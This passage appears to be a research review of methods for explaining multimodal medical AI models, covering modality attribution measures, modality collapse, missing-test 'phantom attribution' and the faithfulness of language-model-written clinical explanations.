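*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) introduced InterSHAP, which expresses the interaction between data types as a percentage of the model's behaviour. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) adapted it to models that predict survival with glioma, a type of brain tumour. The study compared four ways of combining tissue slides with measurements of gene activity, using data from 575 patients.

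The interaction between slides and gene activity was small in all four models, between 3.0% and 4.8%. The slides contributed 37% to 44% and gene activity 52% to 60%. One model multiplies features from the two modalities, which should favour interactions, but its interaction was only 3.7%. It was also the most accurate, ordering pairs of patients correctly by survival 82% of the time. The least accurate model was correct 64% of the time and had the largest interaction. Most of the benefit of fusion therefore seems to have come from adding two separate sources of evidence, not from patterns that require both.

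If that is true of a model, explaining each modality separately misses little. But the result may not hold for other models. Separate networks had condensed the slides and the genes before the model combined them, and Swift and colleagues note that this may have concealed interactions. Their formula also counts only half of the interaction as defined above, so the percentages would be roughly twice as large by that definition.

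The choice of baseline also affected the measured interaction. In one of the models, the interaction was 3.0% when average features replaced the missing modality and 12.1% when zeros did. The model had never received a modality made up entirely of zeros, so some of the 12.1% probably reflects its response to unfamiliar input.

Another study found a small interaction between modalities. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) added a training objective meant to make a model combine its modalities more. On MIMIC, a large collection of hospital data, the interaction rose from 1.34% to 2.54%.

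A percentage does not show which parts of the data interacted. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates the interaction between each image patch and each word. A positive value means the two contribute more together than separately, and a negative value means they conflict or repeat each other.

### Other measures of a modality's share

MM-SHAP, the measure introduced by Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, starts from small pieces of the input. It calculates a Shapley value for each word fragment and each image patch, removes the minus signs and adds up the results for each modality. The text's share is:

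text share = Φ(text) / [Φ(text) + Φ(image)]

where Φ is the sum of the sizes of a modality's Shapley values.

Earlier researchers removed a modality and measured how much accuracy fell. Parcalabescu and Frank object that this fails when the model is wrong. A model may answer wrongly because it misread an X-ray. If the answer is still wrong without the X-ray, accuracy does not change and the X-ray appears irrelevant. MM-SHAP measures each modality's effect on the output instead of on accuracy, so it also works for wrong answers.

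Removing the minus signs causes another problem. Suppose parts of an image raise the risk by 0.34 and other parts lower it by 0.20, while every entry in the table raises it, by 0.42 in total. The image's net effect is 0.14, a quarter of the overall rise of 0.56. MM-SHAP would give the image 0.54 out of 0.96, or 56%. That is a fair measure of how much the image moved the prediction in either direction, but a doctor could easily read it as the share of the risk that came from the image. MM-SHAP also has no separate term for interactions.

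Occlusion is a simpler method. The software hides part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, used occlusion to build a measure of how much each modality contributes to a medical model's output. Like MM-SHAP, the measure does not depend on whether the model's prediction is correct, and it works with any type of model.

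Occlusion can miss a modality whose information is also available in another modality. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.20 with neither modality and 0.80 with the image, the tabular data or both. Hiding only one of them leaves the predicted risk at 0.80. The table compares three calculations for this patient and the earlier one.

| Calculation | First patient: image, table | Patient with overlapping data: image, table |
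|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.14, 0.42 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Hiding one whole modality at a time | 0.16, 0.44 | 0, 0 |
| Separate interaction | 0.12, 0.40, interaction 0.04 | 0.60, 0.60, interaction −0.60 |

Only the last row makes the overlap visible, through the large negative interaction.

Medical data often overlap in this way. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) removed whole groups of inputs from a model and measured how much AUC fell. For diagnosis, removing brain volumes measured on MRI lowered AUC by 0.099, and removing PET scans and spinal-fluid markers lowered it by 0.022. For predicting who would get worse, removing cognitive tests lowered AUC the most, by 0.062, and removing brain volumes lowered it by only 0.016. The researchers warn that correlated groups can distort these figures, and that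 the model may react to the unusual pattern of missing data. AUC rose when they removed family history, but they say this does not mean that family history protects against the disease.

### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, replaced the usual baseline with edited versions of the patient's own data. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), has three steps:

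1. Generative models propose small changes to the image and the text, and the software keeps versions that change the classifier's answer.
2. The classifier runs on the four combinations of original and edited data.
3. The software calculates the image's effect, the text's effect and their interaction, all in log-odds.

An average baseline shows why a patient's prediction differs from a typical patient's, while CMA shows which modality separates the patient from a similar case with a different answer. CMA also gives the user the edited data, such as an X-ray with a marker erased.

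Hasić and colleagues tested CMA and other methods on classifiers they had trained to rely on a known modality. Each input paired a picture of a handwritten digit with a text record containing another number. One classifier had to report the digit in the picture, and another had to report the number in the text. The table shows how often each method identified the right modality for 100 inputs, and the average share it gave to that modality.

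| Method | Picture classifier: correct | Share for picture | Text classifier: correct | Share for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 94% | 84% | 12% | 23% |
| KernelSHAP | 100% | 63% | 40% | 48% |
| MM-SHAP | 28% | 45% | 97% | 65% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 91% | 100% | 92% |
| CMA | 100% | 88% | 100% | 89% |

KernelSHAP and Input × Gradient tended to attribute predictions to the image, and MM-SHAP to the text, even when the classifier relied on the other modality. These three methods add up attributions from many small pieces of the input, whereas InterSHAP and CMA treat each modality as a single unit, which probably explains much of their advantage. The task was easy because each classifier needed only one modality, so the results do not show whether a method is right when it reports that one modality contributed 60% to a clinical model's prediction.

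CMA did no better than InterSHAP at identifying which modality decided the prediction, but it could also locate the evidence. The researchers trained a classifier on 2,182 chest X-ray studies and added a hospital marker to the images in 6% of them, always with the label "abnormal". CMA's edits overlapped with the marker with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.84, against 0.15 for the best competing method. CMA takes 45 to 71 seconds per input, so Hasić and colleagues recommend it for audits rather than immediate use.

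They also applied CMA to a commercial model, using 47 published dermatology cases. The text's share rose from 30% for the shortest case descriptions to 53% for the longest, while the image's share fell from 42% to 16%. The share from the interaction of text and image ranged from 28% to 38%, far larger than in the glioma models. The tasks, models and baselines all differed, so there is no reason to expect one typical figure for medicine.

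### Sixteen heatmap methods on brain tumours

Radiologists usually examine a brain tumour on several types of MRI image, called sequences, which show different properties of the same tissue. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) tested whether heatmaps can show which sequence a model used and which features it used within that sequence. They trained convolutional networks to tell low-grade from high-grade gliomas using four sequences: T1, T1 with a contrast agent (T1C), T2 and FLAIR. The networks were right for about 88% of patients. They then applied 16 post hoc explanation methods to the networks.

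The researchers ranked the sequences by Shapley value, which is each sequence's share of the network's accuracy on the test patients. They then compared this ranking with a ranking by the total heat each method gave the sequences. A score of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

They also proposed a metric called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), which considers location as well:

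MSFI = Σ φₘ × (heat inside the tumour in sequence m / all heat in sequence m) / Σ φₘ

Here φₘ is the importance of sequence m. The metric runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to more important sequences. On real scans, experts' outlines of the tumour supplied the right location, so MSFI measured plausibility. To test faithfulness, the researchers made synthetic scans in which the tumour's shape on T1C always matched the diagnosis and its shape on FLAIR matched it 70% of the time. The network trained on these scans relied on T1C alone.

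The table shows seven of the 16 methods. The last column is the average rating from six neurosurgeons, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Ranking of sequences | MSFI, real scans | MSFI, synthetic scans | Surgeons' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
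| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | Not possible | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

Most methods ranked the sequences roughly correctly, although their results varied widely between patients. DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP builds on, was in the middle. Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP and feature permutation produced one heatmap for all four sequences, so they could not rank the sequences. No method reached 0.5 on the synthetic scans, where the researchers knew what the network used.

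Even the best-scoring method there may not reflect how the network made its predictions. Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges, and the diagnosis in the synthetic scans depended on the tumour's outline, so tracing edges alone could produce a good score.

MSFI can also fail to penalise heat in the wrong sequences, because it divides the heat inside the tumour by the total heat *within the same sequence*. In the synthetic test, only T1C had any weight, so a heatmap with 1% of its heat in T1C, all of it inside the tumour, would score a perfect 1 even if the other 99% lay in sequences that the network ignored. The separate ranking test would catch this.

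The surgeons (five residents and a fellow) rated how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement. One said that 90% of the time reading such a scan is spent on T1C and wanted the heatmaps to give it priority. The surgeons hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They rated SmoothGrad highest, although it was among the worst on the synthetic scans. Jin and colleagues noticed that doctors tended to assume the heatmaps were completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the network's suggestion according to whether the heatmap looked sensible. Judging predictions this way would not have worked well here, because MSFI scores for right and wrong predictions largely overlapped.

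A later chest X-ray benchmark by Xiong and colleagues tests whether heatmaps find the right region of a single image, and a later study by Hasić and colleagues tests whether explanation methods find the right modality. Neither repeats the earlier test of whether a heatmap finds the right feature in the right MRI sequence.

### How fusion changes the explanation

Two models can receive the same data, perform about equally well and still have different explanations. Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, trained models to distinguish healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. They used 6,479 MRI scans, each paired with seven clinical and demographic variables. One model concatenated the features learned from the scans and the variables, and another combined them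 with cross-attention. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.850 and 0.855.

Brima and colleagues compared SHAP values from two models for three patients. The models used identical clinical variables and put each patient in the same category, but the SHAP values for those variables differed between the models. Brima and colleagues conclude that the fusion method affects how much each clinical variable contributes.

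Both sets of SHAP values may be faithful, since each describes a different model. They would mislead a doctor who took them as facts about the patient, for example that her age matters more to her diagnosis than her genotype. The evidence is also thin, because the researchers showed the difference in three examples and did not measure it across the whole group. Training the same design twice might also change the SHAP values, so a firm conclusion would require training each design repeatedly.

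The cross-attention model also shows that an attention map can reveal little about how a model combines different kinds of data. As Brima and colleagues describe it, the clinical data form a single token, so that token gets an attention weight of 1 for every patient, whatever the scan or the table contains.

Jia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in the benchmark *VT-Bench*. They replaced either the image features or the tabular features with their average and measured how much the error changed. The image's share is the change from replacing the image features, divided by the sum of the sizes of both changes. A negative share means the model did better without the real image. The table shows the image's share, in percent, for four fusion models and for Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model.

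| Model | Skin cancer | Breast cancer | Pneumonia | Length of hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP | 0.0 | 16.7 | −49.4 | 12.8 |
| Max | 0.0 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 29.1 |
| Concat | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 40.3 |
| DAFT | 0.0 | −57.1 | 23.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 44.1 | 28.9 | 11.9 | 65.6 |

The share depends heavily on the model, so the image can matter more to one model than to another on the same medical task. Because these shares are based on errors, the objection by Parcalabescu and Frank applies to them. If replacing the image made five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the image's share would be zero even though ten predictions had changed.

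### Modality collapse

All four fusion models had an image share of zero for skin cancer. Researchers call it modality collapse when a model uses only some of its modalities. Such a model may seem to confirm a finding from two sources when it has used only one. It may also stop working if the modality it relies on is missing for a patient.

A share of zero is sometimes reasonable. For skin cancer, a model could reasonably learn to ignore the images, because the best table-only model was right for 84% of patients and the best image-only model for 58%. But the four fusion models were right for only 67% to 75%, so adding images to the table had not helped. A share of zero is more worrying for pneumonia, where the Concat model's image share was zero even though the best image-only model was slightly more accurate than the best table-only model (71.9% against 69.9%).

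Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model may stop using one modality, including that it learns from some modalities faster than others and that the modalities require conflicting adjustments during training. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the layers that join the modalities. A neuron in these layers may respond both to a useful pattern in the laboratory values and to noise from the scan. Strengthening the neuron adds noise, and weakening it loses the useful pattern. Training can then settle on a compromise in which the scan's useful patterns contribute nothing. Neurons mix modalities more often as a model joins more of them. In the paper's theory, at least half of the neurons in these layers do so when there are two modalities of equal size, and at least two-thirds when there are three.

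They propose training the network for the neglected modality to imitate the network for the dominant one before joining the two. They prove that this frees capacity that the fusion layers can use to separate noise from useful patterns, and report that experiments, including some on hospital records, support the theory.

A model that collapses onto one kind of data can favor either text or images. Parcalabescu and Frank measured six vision-language models on general images and found that some relied more on text, one relied more on images and one was balanced.

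### When text overrides the image

Medical vision-language models seem to rely more on text than on images. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 10,000 chest X-rays with radiology reports and 2,000 eye images with clinical notes. The models had to determine whether the X-ray was abnormal or whether the patient had glaucoma. The researchers then replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

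Replacing the image had little effect, but replacing the text often reversed the answer. With Qwen-2 VL, replacing the text turned more than 60% of the answers on chest X-rays from right to wrong. The models were also overconfident in these wrong answers. LLaVA-Med, which was trained on medical data, showed a smaller difference between the effects of replacing text and replacing images, but was still vulnerable.

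A radiology report is an expert's description of the same X-ray, so it can be reasonable for a model to rely on it. But a model that does so cannot serve as a check on the report. If someone attaches the wrong report to an X-ray, the model will probably follow that report.

Mentioning an image can change a model's predictions even when no image is supplied. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) gave 12 open vision-language models clinical data from 701 patients with depression and 1,071 people without it, and asked the models whether each person had depression. In one version, they added a statement that MRI data were available but did not supply any. The table shows the F1 scores of the two small models whose scores changed most.

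| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data only | 0.153 | 0.064 |
| With a mention of MRI | 0.728 | 0.480 |
| With a false mention of functional MRI | 0.702 | 0.361 |
| With a passage about the weather | 0.056 | 0.031 |

The mention made both models more likely to answer "depression", for people with and without the disease. This explains part of the gain, because the models had rarely given that answer before. It cannot explain the whole gain in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, because calling everyone depressed would score only 0.57. The mention may have improved the model's threshold for answering "depression", so that it made better use of the clinical data it already had.

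Adding real scans made little further difference to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which then scored 0.723. Replacing the scans with unrelated pictures, such as a photograph of a dog, did not consistently lower scores across the 12 models. Mentioning MRI changed the larger models little, but on a second dataset, about cognitive decline, it made several models worse.

### What a modality-level tool can detect

A tool that measures each modality's share can detect collapse, because the neglected modality's share will be close to zero across many patients. It can also flag a single unusual prediction. In the X-ray experiment by Hasić and colleagues, the image's average share was 19% without the hospital marker and 78% with it. CMA flagged every case in which the classifier had followed the marker and raised no false alarms at the same threshold, but the test started with only ten X-rays of each kind. CMA compares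 each patient with a reference group. If most images in that group had the marker, a high image share would look normal, and CMA might miss the fault.

A modality's share of the prediction does not show whether the model used the right evidence within that modality. A pneumonia model that relies on a metal token in the image can have the same image share as one that relies on the lung. Telling them apart requires a heatmap, an edited image or a test at another hospital.

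The boundary between modalities can also mislead. Brain volumes in a table come from an MRI scan, and a radiology report describes an X-ray, so a model with a low image share may still depend on information from an image. Conversely, a model that reads letters printed on an X-ray is using text that counts as part of the image.

All these measures need a sensible substitute for the modality they remove, which is harder to define when the patient never had the test. The result also depends on how an auditor removes the modality. Removing both the scans and the passage introducing them would lower Qwen2.5-VL-3B's F1 score from 0.723 to 0.153, and the scans would appear responsible for almost all of its performance. Removing the scans but keeping the passage would give a score of 0.728, and the scans would appear to contribute nothing.

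## Explanations when tests are missing and when a language model writes them

Suppose the memory clinic's model learned from MRI scans, cognitive tests, genotypes, spinal-fluid results and PET scans that show amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The 74-year-old patient has had neither a PET scan nor a lumbar puncture. The software has to handle the missing results, and an explanation method may then attribute part of the prediction to tests the patient never had. If a language model turns these attributions into a written report, it can repeat that error or add new ones.

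Kamalov (2026) measured both problems in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*. The data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large study in which missing tests are common. Of 763 people with mild cognitive impairment, 382 had no amyloid PET scan and 232 had no spinal-fluid results.

### Five ways to fill the gap

The model predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. It is a transformer that turns each of six modalities into one token: MRI measurements, amyloid PET, spinal fluid, APOE genotype, cognitive tests and demographic facts. Kamalov compared five ways of handling an absent modality:

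- **Mean value:** the average from the training patients replaces each missing number.
- **Multiple imputation:** software estimates 20 sets of plausible values from the patient's other data, runs the model on each and averages the results.
- **Learned placeholder:** training hides modalities at random, and the model learns a stand-in token for each one.
- **Dropping the input:** the model leaves out the token altogether, after training in which modalities were again absent at random.
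- **Missingness flag:** the average fills the gap, and an extra input records that the modality is missing.

All five predicted about equally well, with AUCs of 0.881 to 0.897 when modalities were missing and 0.907 to 0.916 on complete data. A developer therefore has little reason to choose between them based on accuracy, but their explanations differed more.

### Credit for tests that nobody did

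Phantom attribution is credit that an explanation gives to a modality that was never observed for the patient. Kamalov measures it as a share of all the credit:

phantom share = Σₖ∈M |φₖ| / Σₖ |φₖ|

Here φₖ is the Shapley value of modality k, and M is the set of absent modalities. The top sum covers only M, and the bottom sum covers all six modalities.

Suppose the memory-clinic patient's attributions, in percentage points, are +12 for cognitive tests, +5 for MRI, +2 for genotype, −1 for demographic facts, −3 for PET and +2 for spinal fluid. The phantom share is (3 + 2) / 25, or 20%. A doctor could easily read the −3 as a reassuring PET result, although the patient never had a PET scan.

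To find out what missing tests would have contributed, Kamalov used the 307 people who had all six modalities, 91 of whom developed dementia. Kamalov hid each of the 15 possible combinations of MRI, PET, spinal fluid and genotype, recorded the predictions and attributions, then restored the hidden results and ran the model again. The table shows the average phantom share over these combinations, using two baselines.

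| How the model handled the gap | Baseline: one average patient | Baseline: a sample of real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Multiple imputation | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Dropping the input | 19.0% | 13.1% |
| Missingness flag | 11.8% | 11.7% |

Mean filling gives the missing test zero attribution because the baseline is the average patient. Suppose the model predicts a 30% risk when the training average fills in for a missing PET result. The average patient has the same PET value, so swapping the two doesn't change the prediction, and PET's attribution is zero. Now suppose the baseline is two real people, and the model predicts 20% with the first person's low PET value and 60% with the second person's high one. The average prediction is 40%, so the filled-in PET value receives an attribution of 30 − 40 = −10 percentage points. A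 developer who reported only the first baseline could claim to have eliminated phantom attribution without changing the model.

With the baseline of real patients, the phantom share ranged from 12% to 23% across the five methods. It rose steadily with the number of missing tests, from 5–10% with one missing to 28–45% with all four missing. Amyloid PET, the modality most often missing in the full dataset, accounted for the largest part of it.

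Kamalov had expected little or no phantom attribution when the model dropped the input, because nothing then replaces the missing result. One possible reason for the 13% is that a missing test can itself be informative. Doctors may order a PET scan only for certain patients, and a model could learn from that. This explanation would fit a model trained on ordinary records better than this one, which was trained on people with complete data, with modalities hidden at random. The measure cannot separate credit for invented values from credit for a test being missing.

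A developer can at least label the credit that SHAP assigns to missing data. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, predicted which psychiatric patients would return to an emergency department within 30 days. The records left exercise habits unclear for 60% of visits, so the researchers added an input for whether staff had documented them, aiming to stop SHAP from attributing risk to missingness itself. SHAP can still assign credit to this input, but a doctor would then see "exercise not documented" and not mistake the credit for a fact about the patient's exercise.

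### What language models wrote about the missing tests

Kamalov then asked four language models to turn the attributions into reports of up to 200 words for a memory-clinic doctor. Three were versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model that anyone can download, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The fourth was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. They wrote 51,200 reports in total about 40 people, covering every combination of missing tests, all five ways of filling the gap and four kinds of instruction:

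- **Plain:** the prompt listed the attributions and the observed modalities but did not point out that anything was missing.
- **Named:** the prompt also named the absent modalities and told the language model to mention them.
- **Template:** the language model filled in fixed fields, including one for the absent tests and one for the likely effect of obtaining each.
- **Checked:** software compared the statements in the completed template with the prediction model's behaviour and returned any that failed, for up to three rounds of revision.

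The table gives the percentages for the three open-weight models together and for Sonnet 5.5.

| Instruction | Absent tests acknowledged: open-weight, Sonnet | Advice on missing tests correct: open-weight, Sonnet | Direction of effects correct: open-weight, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.9, 90.0 | 38.7, 16.8 | 86.6, 99.9 |
| Named | 88.1, 88.2 | 26.8, 6.3 | 88.2, 99.9 |
| Template | 84.8, 94.5 | 40.5, 81.5 | 86.1, 100 |
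| Checked | 83.6, 95.2 | 69.4, 99.9 | 88.0, 100 |

Naming the absent tests in the prompt nearly doubled how often the open-weight models acknowledged that they were missing. It also reduced the share of statements that cited an absent test as evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%. The share of reports with this error is higher than the share of statements, because each report contains many statements. In a sample of reports written from the plain prompt, a language model acting as judge found the error in 17.5%. One report in a separate sample treated four missing tests as reassuring negative findings.

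Phantom attribution in the prediction model made these errors more likely. Kamalov estimates that raising the phantom share from 0% to 100% would double the odds that a statement cited an absent test. By the same estimate, going from 12% to 23%, the range between the five methods, would raise the odds by only about 8%. Each additional missing test raised them by 137%.

### Advice on which test to order

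A doctor may want to know whether a missing test is worth ordering. Kamalov scored advice on this question by restoring the hidden result and checking whether the predicted risk moved by at least 10 percentage points. Restoring PET moved the risk that much in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the model had filled the gap, compared with 3% to 10% for the genotype.

Before it was checked, the open-weight models' advice was correct only 27% to 41% of the time. In 71% of their statements, they wrote that a test would change the assessment, but it did so in 26%. The prompt did not include information on how the prediction model would respond to a new result.

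Sonnet 5.5 did even worse with the plain and named prompts, although part of this may be due to the scoring. Kamalov's breakdown of its advice omits 386 of its 5,223 statements, and the totals match only if nearly all of these counted as wrong. They may have been vague statements, such as that a test "could help". Kamalov also describes Sonnet 5.5 as biased in the opposite direction from the open-weight models, because it usually wrote that a test would not matter. That was usually true, and its errors in the breakdown overrated the test about five times as often as they underrated it. But with a threshold of 5 percentage points, it missed between 28% and 70% of the real changes, depending on the test.

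Checking raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for Sonnet 5.5. The 69% is still poor, because always writing "this test would not change the prediction" would have been right about 74% of the time on the tests those models discussed. On the tests Sonnet 5.5 discussed, it would have been right about 83% of the time.

A clinic could not achieve the second figure by the same method, because the checking software had access to the hidden test result, and a real patient has no result yet. Kamalov suggests running the prediction model on hypothetical results instead, or leaving this advice out. If the patient's risk is 40% now, and would be 60% after a positive PET scan and 25% after a negative one, either result would move it by more than 10 points. If the risk would instead be 44% or 35%, neither result would move it that much. The study did not evaluate this approach. It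 would also show only whether the test changes the model's prediction, not whether the patient would benefit.

### Errors that checking missed

Checking hardly improved the accuracy of statements about direction, such as whether a small hippocampus raised or lowered the predicted risk. The open-weight models got 86.6% of these right with the plain prompt and 88.0% after checking, a difference that could be due to chance. The checking software missed most of these statements. In the sampled reports, it identified 120 statements about direction or ranking, while the judge found 8,615 about direction alone. Reports often express direction through a heading or the framing of a list, which simple rules don't detect.

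The share of open-weight reports with at least one direction error fell from 57% to 42%, but mainly because checked reports were shorter and contained fewer statements about direction. The size of the language model mattered much more. With the template, accuracy on direction rose from 74% for the smallest Qwen model to 92% for the largest.

Some checked reports also used phantom attribution as a reason not to order a test. For example, some said a PET scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, but that contribution came from whatever had replaced the missing scan. The judge found this reasoning in 7.8% of the open-weight reports it sampled and 5.4% of those by Sonnet 5.5.

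The open-weight models sometimes made the opposite mistake and listed a test as missing when the patient had had it. This happened in 3.0% of reports on patients with complete data, compared with 0.2% of the others. It was most common when the prompt told the language model to name missing tests, and it never happened with the template, which had a field that could be left empty.

All this evidence comes from one research cohort, and only 12 of the 40 people in the reports developed dementia. The results were similar for 60 other people whose tests were really missing. With the plain prompt, the open-weight models acknowledged 44% of the missing tests, compared with 50% for matching combinations of hidden tests.

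The grading is a greater weakness. Kamalov had planned for two people to annotate 200 reports and two doctors to rate 50, but language models did most of the validation. One model, Claude Fable 5.1, annotated 50 reports. One doctor then reviewed the annotations, which is easier than annotating from scratch, and accepted them all unchanged. The model had marked a wrong direction or a false fact about the patient, such as the wrong sex, in 27 of the 50 reports. The checking software had flagged none of them. All 50 reports came from the open-weight models, so the annotations do not confirm the near-perfect direction scores that judges from the same company gave Sonnet 5.5.

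### Other studies of written attributions

Some developers try to stop the language model from inventing statements by restricting its input. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* gives the language model only predicted probabilities and SHAP contributions, and tells it not to add diagnoses, treatments or causal claims.

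In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model the records of intensive-care patients and their predicted risk of death, but no SHAP values. In half of the 14 cases they could compare, the model's explanation named none of the three inputs that SHAP ranked highest. When they split the work into four steps, including one that consulted clinical guidelines, a score for use of guidelines rose from 0.14 to 0.76, but overlap with the SHAP ranking fell from 0.17 to 0.08 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Fourteen cases are too few to establish a trend, but they illustrate how a language model can write a sensible account of the patient that has little to do with the prediction. Zhu and colleagues also warn that such text can sound too certain when data are missing. In their test data,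 82% of patients had no recorded value for lactate, an important sign of severe illness.

Results are better when the language model receives the attributions. In *NEURON* (2026), written explanations covered inputs that carried 94% of the SHAP total and scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.56 for the raw SHAP values. The coverage figure does not show whether the text correctly said that each input raised or lowered the prediction. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o intensive-care data with and without the predicted risk and SHAP values. Adding them raised the quality scores of its reports by 1.2 to 5.3 points out of 100, depending on the prompt, while a better prompt raised the scores by about 20 points. Another language model scored the reports on the quality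 of their clinical advice, not on whether they matched the prediction model.

More thorough checking might catch the direction errors that Kamalov's software missed. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the rank, direction and value of every input that a text mentions. The system then compares these with the SHAP table and returns any mismatches for correction. The check depends on the language model extracting them correctly.

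Errors may also affect some groups more than others. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. The models made plausible but false statements more often for some groups, because certain values in those groups' records triggered the errors. Revealing a characteristic such as sex or race also led to shorter or more negative explanations for some groups. Using a more accurate language model removed the difference in false statements, and withholding the characteristic mostly removed the differences in length and tone. Withholding it would be harder in medicine, where an explanation may make no sense without the patient's age or sex.

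### Models that explain their own answers

In the systems above, a language model describes another model's prediction, so researchers can compare the description with the attributions. A vision-language model that reads a scan and gives reasons for its own answer does not provide attributions, so researchers have to change the image or the stated reasons and see whether the answer changes.

The most extreme test is to supply no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about images they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent scans, heart tracings and skin photographs, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than it reported a normal result.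 If an upload failed, a doctor could therefore be given a detailed explanation of a scan the model never received.

Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four open models to classify mammograms, state their confidence and explain their answers. On the standard scale for mammogram findings, none of them did better than always choosing the most common category. Their answers and explanations usually agreed, but in 56% to 92% of cases with a readable explanation, both were wrong. The researchers also tested the models with the mammogram removed or replaced by a blank image or an unrelated photograph. In these tests, one model, MedGemma, never chose "none of the above" on the findings scale and still reported a confidence of about 95 out of 100. When asked about breast density, it chose "none of the above" only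 13% of the time. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, similarly found that models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the X-ray than when it did not.

A correct answer can also come with an explanation that contradicts it. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, a model correctly chose the category for an incomplete assessment but described the breast as normal. Another model also described the breast as normal and chose the category for a normal breast. An accuracy test would reward the first model and penalise the second, although only the second gave an explanation that supported its answer.

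Models are also poor at predicting how missing information would change their answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models on non-medical tasks, such as identifying a film's genre from its poster or plot summary alone. When given the missing half, the typical model changed 70% of its answers on the film task. Across all the tasks, the typical model had predicted a change in fewer than 10% of cases. These models underrated the missing evidence, whereas the open-weight models in the dementia study overrated it, so a clinic cannot assume that models always err in the same direction.

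Other experiments suggest that a model's stated reasons are related to its answers. In *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as the side or severity of an abnormality, and then let the model finish its answer. When the edit should have changed the answer, it did so as expected in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When the researchers presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that general language models' explanations help an observer predict how those models will answer related questions.

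But an answer can follow from the stated reasons even if they do not describe the scan. In Bhowal and colleagues' experiment, both models relied on the text even more when a grey square replaced the image. The models were also least likely to change their answers when the edit swapped left and right, a detail that can determine which side a surgeon operates on.

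## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

To find out whether explanations improve doctors' decisions, researchers need to compare doctors who see a model's prediction with doctors who see the same prediction and an explanation. Comparing doctors who see both with doctors who have no AI is not enough, because the prediction alone may account for the whole benefit.

Researchers also need to report results separately for the model's right and wrong predictions. Suppose a memory clinic's model is right about 90 of 100 patients. With predictions alone, doctors make the right decision for 80 of those 90 patients and 6 of the other 10, or 86 in total. With explanations as well, they make the right decision for 85 of the 90 and 3 of the 10, or 88 in total. They make more right decisions overall but catch only half as many of the model's mistakes. The tendency to follow a machine's advice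 even when it is wrong is called automation bias.

### What 51 studies measured

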